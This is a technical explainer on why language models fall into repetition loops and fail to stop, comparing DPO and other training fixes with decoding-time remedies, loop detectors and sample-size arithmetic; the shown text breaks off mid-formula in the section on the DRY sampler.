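# Direct Preference Optimization against repetition and runaway generation, compared with decoding-time remedies

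## Why models repeat themselves, and the two places to intervene

A large language model sometimes fails to finish its answer. It keeps repeating a word, a sentence or a whole line of reasoning, or it just keeps writing, until it reaches the operator's length limit. Engineers can address this by changing the procedure that picks each word as the model runs, or by training the model further. One such training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

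Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, describe a typical case. Their system reads the program code behind financial transactions and draws diagrams of it in PlantUML, a text notation in which the keyword `endif` closes a conditional branch. The model would begin with a valid diagram and then go on writing closing statements until it ran out of room. Schematically:

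```
if (enough funds?) then (yes)
  :debit account;
else (no)
  :reject transaction;
endif
endif
endif
endif
...
```

All but one of the `endif` lines are *degenerate generation*, meaning output that repeats itself without purpose or runs on without ending. The repeated line forms a *loop*, a span of text that the model writes back to back, often until it reaches the length limit. The example also shows *non-termination*, where the model never produces a stop signal. This can happen without a loop, for instance when a model keeps adding new but pointless paragraphs. With these failures, a job that normally took Wang and colleagues about 28 minutes could take anywhere from 40 to 160.

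Loops are not always verbatim. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes tight loops from soft ones, in which the numbers in a list keep increasing but entry after entry repeats the same answer.

### How a loop sustains itself

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of these steps:

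$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The answer ends when the model generates the *end-of-sequence (EOS) token*, which it predicts like any other token in the vocabulary. Under *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, the diagram above continues as long as `endif` is even slightly more probable than EOS.

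A model that has written `endif` forty times tends to write it again because each repeat raises the probability of the next one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) observed this in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases made of random words. They also had the model continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens and counted how many continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, 73.66% did, compared with 0.28% of the human originals.

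Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more closely on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed the model a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each repetition. For the sentence "I love oranges", this means comparing the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". A single earlier occurrence made more than 90% of tokens more probable. The average probability then rose with almost every further repetition until it levelled off. It rose faster for ordinary sentences than for strings of random words, which makes greedy decoding vulnerable to repetition, because the sentences it produces have high probability to begin with.

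A loop gets harder to leave the longer it runs, as the probability of each repeated token rises. If the repeated span is ten tokens long and the software draws each token at random according to its probability, then at 0.8 per token the chance of another complete repeat is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so random drawing usually breaks the loop. At 0.99 per token the chance is 90%. At 0.9999 it is 99.9%, and the loop will run for about a thousand passes. Greedy decoding can't leave the loop even at 0.8, because it always picks the most probable token, which is already the next one in the span.

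Human text contains very little repetition. Xu and colleagues reported a rate of 0.02% for consecutive sentence repeats in their Wikipedia corpus. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable text is never quite what a person would write. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would fix the problem. They were only partly right, because looping became milder as models grew and their training data improved. It then came back with *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

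### What the reasoning models add

Wang and colleagues consider greedy decoding the root cause of looping, since it follows a single path and cannot leave it. It can't be the whole explanation, because models differ enormously in how often they loop under greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and drew 20 answers per problem at each setting. They counted an answer as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared in it at least 20 times. The *loop rate* is the share of sampled answers that a stated detector flags as looping.

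Under greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model had a loop rate of 76%, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small "student" model, looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the "teacher" whose answers it learned from, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning.

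The researchers also examined where one such loop began. On a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, the student kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's five did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at moderate randomness and had GPT-5 check them for any of the insights needed to solve the problem. It found at least one in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's. This is only one problem, but the difference is large, and because both models continued from the same text, it comes from the probabilities they assign to what follows.

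How would a learning error turn into a loop? Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms, and the simpler one fits in a few lines. Suppose that at some step the teacher makes progress with probability $1-p$ and does something circular, such as restating a fact or starting over, with probability $p$. Suppose also that the student cannot tell the correct step from the other members of a set of $n$ plausible ones. Training then leads the student to spread its bets. Each of the $n$ steps gets probability $(1-p)/n$, while the circular step, which is easy to learn, keeps its full $p$. Greedy decoding picks the circular step whenever

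$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$, this happens once $n$ reaches 3, even though the teacher moves forward 70% of the time. The circular step then leads back to the same decision.

The team built a path-finding task with this structure, using $p = 0.3$ and five branches at a junction, and trained small networks on it from scratch. Under greedy decoding the trained network shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, where guessing a branch would give 20%. (These figures come from a later version of the paper, for which the team retrained the networks after a reader pointed out a padding error.)

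The other mechanism doesn't require a hard step. When all five branches are equally good, a network should give each one a probability of 20%. In practice it slightly favors one or two, and its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, so even a slight preference can make the model repeat the same branch. A second real trace looks similar. The student reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake that led to it, several times in a row.

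Pipis and colleagues treat self-reinforcement as a catalyst acting on top of these causes. In one experiment, they made 0.1% of the training examples pure loops. That was too few to change how the network normally began an answer, but once it had started looping, the probability of continuing rose toward 1. This may explain how a model can learn to loop from text that hardly ever repeats. Although few texts repeat endlessly, one that has already repeated itself ten times is probably one of them.

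Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked at a wider range of models and at what happens inside them. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits cycle, from statement loops, in which sentences do. They report no significant link between model size and looping, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Splitting their figures by type of loop removes most of the conflict:

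| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 24.8% | 0.6% |

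In both families of reasoning models, statement loops are rarer in larger models. Numerical loops show no such trend, and they also occur in models without reasoning training. Duan and colleagues suggest that long decimal expansions fill the recent text with repeating digits, and self-reinforcement then continues the repetition.

Statement loops take longer to develop. The model reaches an impasse, and sentences opening with "But" or "Wait" pile up. It restates the same ideas in different words before it repeats any text verbatim. Once the verbatim loop begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops to almost nothing and its internal states become nearly identical from one pass to the next. Duan and colleagues connect this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. Attention concentrates on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent stretch,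 so recent repeats directly influence the next prediction. A comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping answers found that attention shifts before a loop, but this observational evidence doesn't show that the shift causes the loop. A monitor reading the internal states caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops in advance, typically by about 40 sentences, but it also raised false alarms on roughly a quarter to a third of normal answers.

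The relevant position for a repair is the *loop-entry token*, the first token of the first repeat, where the answer goes wrong. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 report by Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, counts these tokens for an early version of one of the company's models. The most common was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But", all words that good answers also need.

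Models can loop even on problems they can solve. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Pipis and colleagues read its answers and found that it often solved the problem, then got stuck repeating that it would now present the answer. This is much closer to the surplus `endif` lines than to a failed proof.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning has no term against loops

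The usual way to adapt a model is *supervised fine-tuning (SFT)*, which trains it to reproduce example answers. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for SFT is the negative log-probability of each token in the example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Every term in this sum concerns a token from a good answer, given the tokens before it in that answer. No example contains three surplus `endif` lines, so the sum doesn't cover what the model predicts after them, and the loss can be very low even when the probabilities there are terrible. SFT may still reduce looping indirectly, by making the model better at the task so that it gets stuck less often.

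Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, held this loss itself responsible for much of the problem. Apart from covering only one token at a time, it pays little attention to which token ranks first, and the ranking is all that greedy decoding uses. Their remedy adds a term that pushes chosen tokens down:

$$-\alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr) - \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

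The right-hand part is the ordinary loss. In the left-hand part, $C_t$ is a set of unwanted tokens at position $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty on them. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of an unwanted token approaches 1. In the basic version, $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. In a sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuation, and the penalty applies to tokens in any phrase it repeats.

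In greedy continuations of Wikipedia text, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates after ordinary training. The basic penalty reduced this to 28.3%, and adding 1,500 updates of the sequence version reduced it to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Prediction quality hardly suffered. The sequence version probably had a larger effect because it trains on the model's own repetitive output, whereas the basic penalty is applied only to human-written contexts.

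Xu and colleagues objected to penalising all repetition because much of it is necessary. Names recur, and a diagram with five branches needs five `endif` lines. Their method, DITTO, fills the model's input with copies of one sentence and trains the model to reduce each token's probability by a fixed factor from one copy to the next. It targets back-to-back repeats of whole sentences and mostly leaves other repetition alone.

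### The DPO loss

DPO contains no rule about repetition. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler way to fit a model to human preferences, and whatever it learns about loops has to come from the training pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers to it. For the diagram task, the *chosen* answer could be a correct diagram that ends, and the *rejected* answer the same diagram with a tail of surplus `endif` lines. The loss is

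$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the change that training has made to the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The other symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser").
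- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, which is again a product over its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
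- $\beta$ is a positive setting that scales the measured change.

Each $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's $\Delta$ increases relative to the rejected answer's. At the start the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and $\sigma$ is one half. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.9 requires a difference of about 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point.

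The formula has its origin in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, one trains a separate model to give each answer a reward $r(x,y)$, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus $\beta$ times a measure of its distance from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

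$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that is impractical to compute. The standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences sets the probability that people prefer one answer to another at $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the DPO loss. It needs no separate reward model and no text generation during training.

DPO does not penalise a token for having appeared before, as unlikelihood training does. If the chosen diagram has five branches, its five `endif` lines are part of the answer that the loss favours. However, DPO requires somebody to supply pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

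### Changing the probabilities or changing the pick

A model's weights determine the probability of every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one using those probabilities. A *decoding-time remedy* changes how the software picks tokens, when it stops, or whether it tries again, without changing the weights. SFT, unlikelihood training, DPO and the direct edits in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* all change the weights. Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of remedy on their diagrams.

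Changing how tokens are picked can greatly reduce repetition without changing the model's weights. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, repetition in GPT-2 Large fell from 73.66% to 0.36%.

A decoding rule cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack. In the path-finding task with a hard junction, Pipis and colleagues found that random sampling greatly reduced looping, but at a temperature of 1 (sampling from the probabilities as they stand) the network still needed 67.4 steps on average, where a perfect learner needs 24.6. When the learning errors were slight, random sampling performed about as well as the teacher, with 29.6 steps against 29.9. In that easier case, it also worked to retrain the network on example paths that mildly favoured unvisited branches.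 The retrained network stopped revisiting branches even under greedy decoding and solved every test case.

Even after retraining, a model needs a decoding rule to choose each token, so how often it loops depends on both its weights and that rule. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, loops in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding but rarely at high temperature. Its answers at high temperature are still much longer than its teacher's.

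## Measuring the fault before treating it

A loop rate describes a model under particular settings, answering particular prompts. Anyone who wants to repair a model needs that number for their own service, and needs to be able to measure it the same way after the repair. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample answers to prompts from the real workload, using the service's own temperature, length limit and prompt format.
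2. Run a loop detector over every answer.
3. Separately, flag every answer that hit the length limit.
4. Read some of the answers by hand, including some that neither check flagged.

The measured rate of degeneration depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On test prompts, 8.6% of the Mistral model's answers degenerated in mathematics, instruction following and general reasoning, compared with 1.1% in programming and medicine. The difficulty of the prompts also affects the rate. Under greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 51% of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers to the hardest contest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

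Some teams test on prompts they already know cause loops. This gives them more loops to count, which helps when comparing two versions of a model, but it overstates the rate in service. A prompt chosen because it looped once will also often not loop the next time, even if the model hasn't changed. The "before" figure therefore has to come from new answers to the same prompts, not the answers used to choose them.

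Checking only the answers flagged for hitting the length limit avoids most of the reading. The test sets of De Negri and colleagues held about 47,000 answers, of which 1,024 hit the limit. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, judged these answers, and human reviewers then read them all. The reviewers found 1,001 to be degenerate and overturned 17 of the model's verdicts, mostly on enumerations and brute-force searches that were still doing useful work. The model's instructions included a test that human readers can also use: would deleting all but the first occurrence of the repeated material remove information that the task needs?

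The weak point of this design is that De Negri and colleagues counted every answer that ended by itself as healthy, without reading it. An answer that loops for a page and then recovers is therefore not counted as a fault. Each answer that was read had only one reviewer, so the study doesn't measure how often two reviewers would disagree.

### Where published detectors draw the line

Repetition detectors use very different thresholds. Liquid AI, which developed the Antidoom repair method, flags an answer if a section repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, use two rules. One flags a string of more than 20 characters that occurs at least seven times anywhere in the answer, and the other flags a string of more than 100 characters that occurs at least twice in a row. They separately count "cycles", in which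 the repetition continues until the model runs out of context. On a set of loop-prone requests, their untreated 7-billion-parameter model produced repetitions in 11.7% of answers and cycles in 2.19%, so the choice of definition alone changes the rate by a factor of about five.

Pipis and colleagues use a much stricter threshold, a 30-gram that appears at least 20 times. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) train models to transcribe scanned pages, and they flag an answer only if it both hits the length limit and contains repeated n-grams.

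All of these rules look for exact copies. Soft loops, where only a counter changes, can escape them. Other detectors measure the text as a whole:

- *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures coverage, meaning how much of the answer a single recurring n-gram accounts for.
- *LoopGuard* (2026) uses two signals: fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct, and the text compresses to less than 12% of its size. It also requires the repetition to persist, so that a brief burst doesn't set off the alarm.
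- *EMO* (2026) combines a search for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens with a check on novelty. Once an answer passes 4,000 tokens, the software stops it if the rate of new tokens has dropped below a tenth of a baseline in three consecutive windows of 200 tokens.
- *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative detector for many languages. It flags answers that consist mostly of one token, answers that a few n-grams dominate, and answers that end in a run of nearly identical tokens.

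*EMO* reports that its detector caught 97% of degenerate answers with no false positives. These results come from a calibration set, so I expect somewhat worse performance on new data.

De Negri and colleagues offer the most useful comparison because they ran several detection rules on the same answers. They set each threshold so that the rule flagged at most 5% of healthy answers in a separate validation set. Counting repeats of an exact n-gram caught 99% of the degenerate answers from Apertus, 91% of those from Mistral and only 81% of those from Llama. A cruder measure, the share of tokens that had already occurred shortly before, caught nearly all the degenerate answers from all three models.

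### One text, several verdicts

In Wang and colleagues' diagrams, twelve nested branches can correctly end in twelve `endif` lines, followed by the line that closes the diagram. Each `endif` is six characters long, including the line break. The table shows how many consecutive `endif` lines it takes to trigger each rule.

| Detector | Rule | `endif` lines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | 4 repeats over 60 characters | 10 |
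| Kutalev and Markoff, scattered | over 20 characters, 7 times | 28 |
| Kutalev and Markoff, back to back | over 100 characters, twice | 34 |
| Pipis and colleagues | a 30-gram, 20 times | 49 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | length limit and repeated n-grams | none, if the answer ends |

(The third column assumes that copies may not overlap under the rules of Kutalev and Markoff, and that each line is one word for Pipis and colleagues. If overlapping copies count, the 28 drops to 10, so it's worth checking how the code counts.)

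With twelve `endif` lines, only Liquid AI's rule flags the diagram. Whether the diagram is wrong depends on how many branches are open at that point. If twelve are open, every `endif` is necessary. If five are open, seven of the `endif` lines are surplus, and the other four rules miss the fault. None of the rules can distinguish these cases, but a PlantUML parser or a script that counts `if` and `endif` lines can.

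Another of Wang and colleagues' tasks has the opposite problem. They prompted the model to list the methods that a piece of code calls, without repeating any. Even one duplicate line is therefore an error, but every general-purpose detector would miss it. When a task has its own rules, a check based on those rules works better than any threshold.

Tables and songs produce false positives in much the same way. If seven rows of a stock list end in "in stock, ships within two days", the list breaks Kutalev and Markoff's rule for scattered repeats, even though each row describes a different product. A refrain of more than 100 characters breaks their other rule if it repeats at the end of the song. A refrain affects the coverage score less, since the verses make up most of the song, but a long table with few distinct entries can still score badly.

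In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking for the IPv6 address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer contains more than 80 zeros in a row. Cursor's loop detector cut the answer off partway, with a message that the model was stuck in a repeating pattern, and did the same with other models. Cursor support agreed that this looked like a false positive and suggested putting the digits in a code block, which worked.

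### Faults that need a different repair

Some models keep generating text when they should stop, for reasons that have little to do with repetition loops, and neither decoding-time remedies nor preference training is the right fix in those cases.

One such reason is that the model never learned to stop. Training software handles examples in batches and pads the shorter ones with a padding token, which it leaves out of the loss. Some models have no padding token, so engineers reuse the EOS token as padding. If the software then drops every EOS token from the loss, it also drops the real one at the end of each answer, and SFT does nothing to raise the probability of stopping. Typically, such a model gives a good answer and then carries on with a second answer, a new question or a loop. Printing one training example with its loss mask shows whether the final EOS is included in the loss. If it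 isn't, the fix is to use a separate padding token and redo the fine-tuning.

A wrong chat template can cause almost the same symptoms. Chat models learn conversations in a fixed format, with special markers at the start and end of each turn. If the server is set to stop at a different end marker from the one the model produces, generation continues, and the model often writes the user's next message as well. Comparing the exact tokens the server sends with those used in training will reveal the mismatch.

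Wang and colleagues document a related fault in the serving software. They ran their model through FastChat, a serving framework that passed requests to vLLM, the engine that generates the text. FastChat did not pass on the sampling settings correctly. A fault like this can make a decoding remedy seem useless when the engine never received it. Wang and colleagues found another way to pass the settings, and they recommend logging the values the engine actually uses.

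Sometimes a valid answer is cut off because the length limit is too low. Cardoso and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens so that dense pages and complex tables would fit. The easiest test is to double the limit and rerun the answers that hit it. Most valid answers will then finish, while loops will run to the new limit.

The last possible cause is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding shifts all the probabilities slightly, which can change whether greedy decoding picks `endif` or EOS when the two are nearly tied. Running the same prompts on the unquantized model shows whether this is the cause. It wasn't for Cardoso and colleagues, whose two released models looped no more often after quantization than before. However, they kept the output layer at full precision because it is sensitive to rounding, and the comparison uses the best-performing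 of three quantized versions, so a cruder quantization might still increase looping.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose that a repaired model gives 30 answers and none of them loops. If its true loop rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no loops in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

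For $n = 30$, the limit is 9.5%, so a model that still loops in almost one answer out of ten would pass this test one time in twenty. The limit is approximately $3/n$.

To show a rate below 1%, we solve for $n$ instead:

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So it takes 299 answers without a single loop. Each loop that does turn up makes the test longer:

| Loops found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
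|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

To show a rate below 0.1%, one needs 2,995 answers with no loops at all.

Published rates often rest on very small counts. Cardoso and colleagues' lowest reported rate, 0.20%, is one page out of 496, with an upper limit just under 1%. Wang and colleagues tested their untreated model twice on 30 cases of the same task and found 4 loops (13%) the first time and 9 (30%) the second. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. If they had introduced a new decoding setting between the two tests, they could easily have believed that it made things worse.

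The arithmetic makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the answers are independent. Loops cluster by prompt, so ten answers to each of 30 prompts give a less precise estimate than one answer to each of 300. Under greedy decoding the ten answers would be practically identical, and the effective sample size would be 30. De Negri and colleagues allow for this in some of their results by leaving out one whole prompt at a time to compute the margin of error.

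The second assumption is that the detector finds every loop. If it catches only 81% of them, as the n-gram rule did on Llama, a true rate of 1% shows up as 0.81%, and the test needs 369 clean answers instead of 299. It's therefore also worth reading some of the answers the detector didn't flag. Finding no loops in a hundred of them puts the share of unflagged answers that contain a loop below about 3%.

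### Rates per answer and per run

Wang and colleagues report that 77.3% of their untreated runs looped, which is 17 out of 22. This sounds far worse than the 10.2% that Liquid AI measured on hard mathematics and coding prompts before its own repair, but the two figures count different things. One of Wang and colleagues' runs processes 20 transactions and calls the model many times for each. A single loop anywhere is enough to spoil the run. With $N$ independent calls and a loop rate of $p$ per answer, the share of runs with a loop is

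$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Each call normally takes 2 to 14 seconds and a healthy run takes about 28 minutes, so a run probably contains between 120 and 840 calls. If a run has 240 calls, a loop rate of 0.6% per answer is enough to make 77% of runs loop.

Wang and colleagues also measured looping rates per answer on separate test cases. Before treatment, these ranged from 13% to 60% depending on the task. If ordinary calls had looped that often, almost no run would have finished cleanly, yet 5 of the 22 did. The test cases must therefore have been much more prone to looping than the average production call.

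Because of the same formula, halving the rate per answer in this example would lower the rate per run only from 77% to 52%. Twenty runs without a loop show only that fewer than 14% of runs loop, but they contain around 4,800 answers, which would put the rate per answer below about 0.06% if those answers were independent. A before-and-after comparison should use the same unit for both measurements, and a report that gives only a rate per run should include the number of answers per run.

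## Decoding-time remedies and their limits

At each step, a language model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The logits affect the probabilities only through their differences. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 6 higher than another's is $e^6$, or about 403, times as probable.

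Most decoding-time remedies either change the logits or exclude some tokens from sampling. To compare them, suppose a model is stuck in a loop. The token that would continue the loop has a logit of 12, and the next most likely token, which hasn't appeared yet, has a logit of 6. This second token could be the first word of a sensible sentence, or it could be EOS. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the loop token has a probability of 99.75%. In a real loop, the gap between the logits varies from token to token and tends to grow with each pass, so this example is somewhat easier to escape than a real loop.

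### Adding randomness

Raising the temperature shrinks the lead, since it divides both logits by the same number:

| Temperature | Chance of leaving the loop, per token | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | forever |
| 0.7 | 0.019% | 5,300 tokens |
| 1.0 | 0.25% | 400 tokens |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 56 tokens |
| 2.0 | 4.7% | 21 tokens |

These figures assume that the software samples from the whole vocabulary, but it usually excludes improbable tokens. There are tens of thousands of them, and together they are probable enough to put nonsense into a long answer. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling is also called top-p sampling, where $p$ is the probability threshold.

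Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a third filter, min-p, whose threshold depends on how confident the model is. A token $v$ stays in the draw if

$$p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most probable token. They suggest a $p_{\text{base}}$ between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows has reached the words "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4%. Top-p then still allows "moisture", whereas min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

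The same filtering prevents the model from leaving a loop. Top-p at 0.95 keeps only the loop token, whose probability alone exceeds the threshold. Min-p at 0.05 removes the rival token because it has only 0.25% of the loop token's probability, below the required 5%. Either filter reduces the chance of leaving the loop from 0.25% per token to zero, so sampling gets as stuck as greedy decoding.

Holtzman and colleagues nearly eliminated repetition in GPT-2 with nucleus sampling. Filtered sampling prevents many loops from starting, but it can't break one that has run for a while. Before a loop is established, the leading token often has a probability well below 0.95, so several candidates remain after filtering and sampling can move the text away from the repetition. Liquid AI still measured substantial looping at a temperature of 0.67.

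Raising the temperature enough to break this loop would ruin most of the model's other answers. In the example, the rival passes either filter only at a temperature slightly above 2. Nguyen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using min-p solved 35.2% of grade-school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7 but 6.2% at 2.0. With top-p, its score fell from 36.1% to zero.

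### Penalising tokens that have already appeared

Penalties lower the logits of used tokens. The *repetition penalty* $r$ divides a positive logit and multiplies a negative one:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i / r & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ z_i \cdot r & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The *presence penalty* $\alpha_p$ subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has appeared at least once, and the *frequency penalty* $\alpha_f$ subtracts an amount for each appearance. With $c_i$ as the number of times token $i$ has appeared, the two together give

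$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha_p \,[c_i > 0] - \alpha_f \, c_i$$

where the bracket is 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise. vLLM offers all three. It limits the presence and frequency penalties to values between −2 and 2 and applies them only to tokens in the answer, while its repetition penalty also covers tokens in the prompt.

Under greedy decoding, the loop breaks as soon as the loop token's logit falls below 6:

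| Penalty | Setting | Loop token's logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.2 | 10 | loop continues |
| Presence | 1.2 | 10.8 | loop continues |
| Presence | 2 (maximum in vLLM) | 10 | loop continues |
| Frequency | 0.5 | 12 − 0.5 per occurrence | breaks after 13 occurrences |
| Frequency | 2 (maximum in vLLM) | 12 − 2 per occurrence | breaks after 4 occurrences |

The presence penalty can't break this loop at any permitted setting, and the repetition penalty would have to exceed 2. Both work on a loop that is just starting, where the lead may be 1 rather than 6. Only the frequency penalty keeps growing with each repetition. Self-reinforcement may outpace it at first, but Xu and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated sentence levels off, so the penalty eventually breaks the loop, though only after the sentence has appeared thirteen times.

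Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but it changes the effect of dividing by the repetition penalty. If the two logits were 40 and 34 instead of 12 and 6, the model would behave identically without a penalty. With a penalty of 1.2, however, the loop token would drop to 33.3, below the other token's 34, and the loop would break. The same setting can therefore be useless for one model and drastic for another, so a value recommended for a different model is a poor guide.

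A presence penalty makes a repeated token less likely relative to a competing token only if the competing token has not yet appeared. If both have appeared, the penalty lowers their logits by the same amount and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This is common in long answers, where most sensible continuations consist of tokens that have already been used.

The order of sampling steps can also make a penalty ineffective. *Sampling parameters*, a documentation page for an open-source inference engine, lists temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, and penalties last. If top-p has already removed every token except the one that continues the loop, a penalty can't bring an alternative back. Other engines apply penalties first, so it's worth checking the order before concluding that a penalty doesn't work.

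### Penalising longer repeats

Single tokens recur in all normal text, so two other methods target repeated sequences instead. A *no-repeat n-gram rule* sets a token's logit to minus infinity if choosing it would complete a sequence of $n$ tokens that the answer already contains, so the token can't be chosen however high its logit was. vLLM has no built-in parameter for this. *Speeding up vllm inference for Qwen2.5-VL*, a thread on its forum, suggests adding the rule as a custom logits processor, a function that edits the logits before each token is chosen.

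The DRY sampler ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), which Weidmann released in 2024, is more gradual. It finds the longest sequence at the end of the text that also occurs earlier, and penalises the token that followed it there. If the matching sequence is $m$ tokens long, the software subtracts

$$\text{multiplier} \times \text{base}^{\,m - \text{allowed length}}$$

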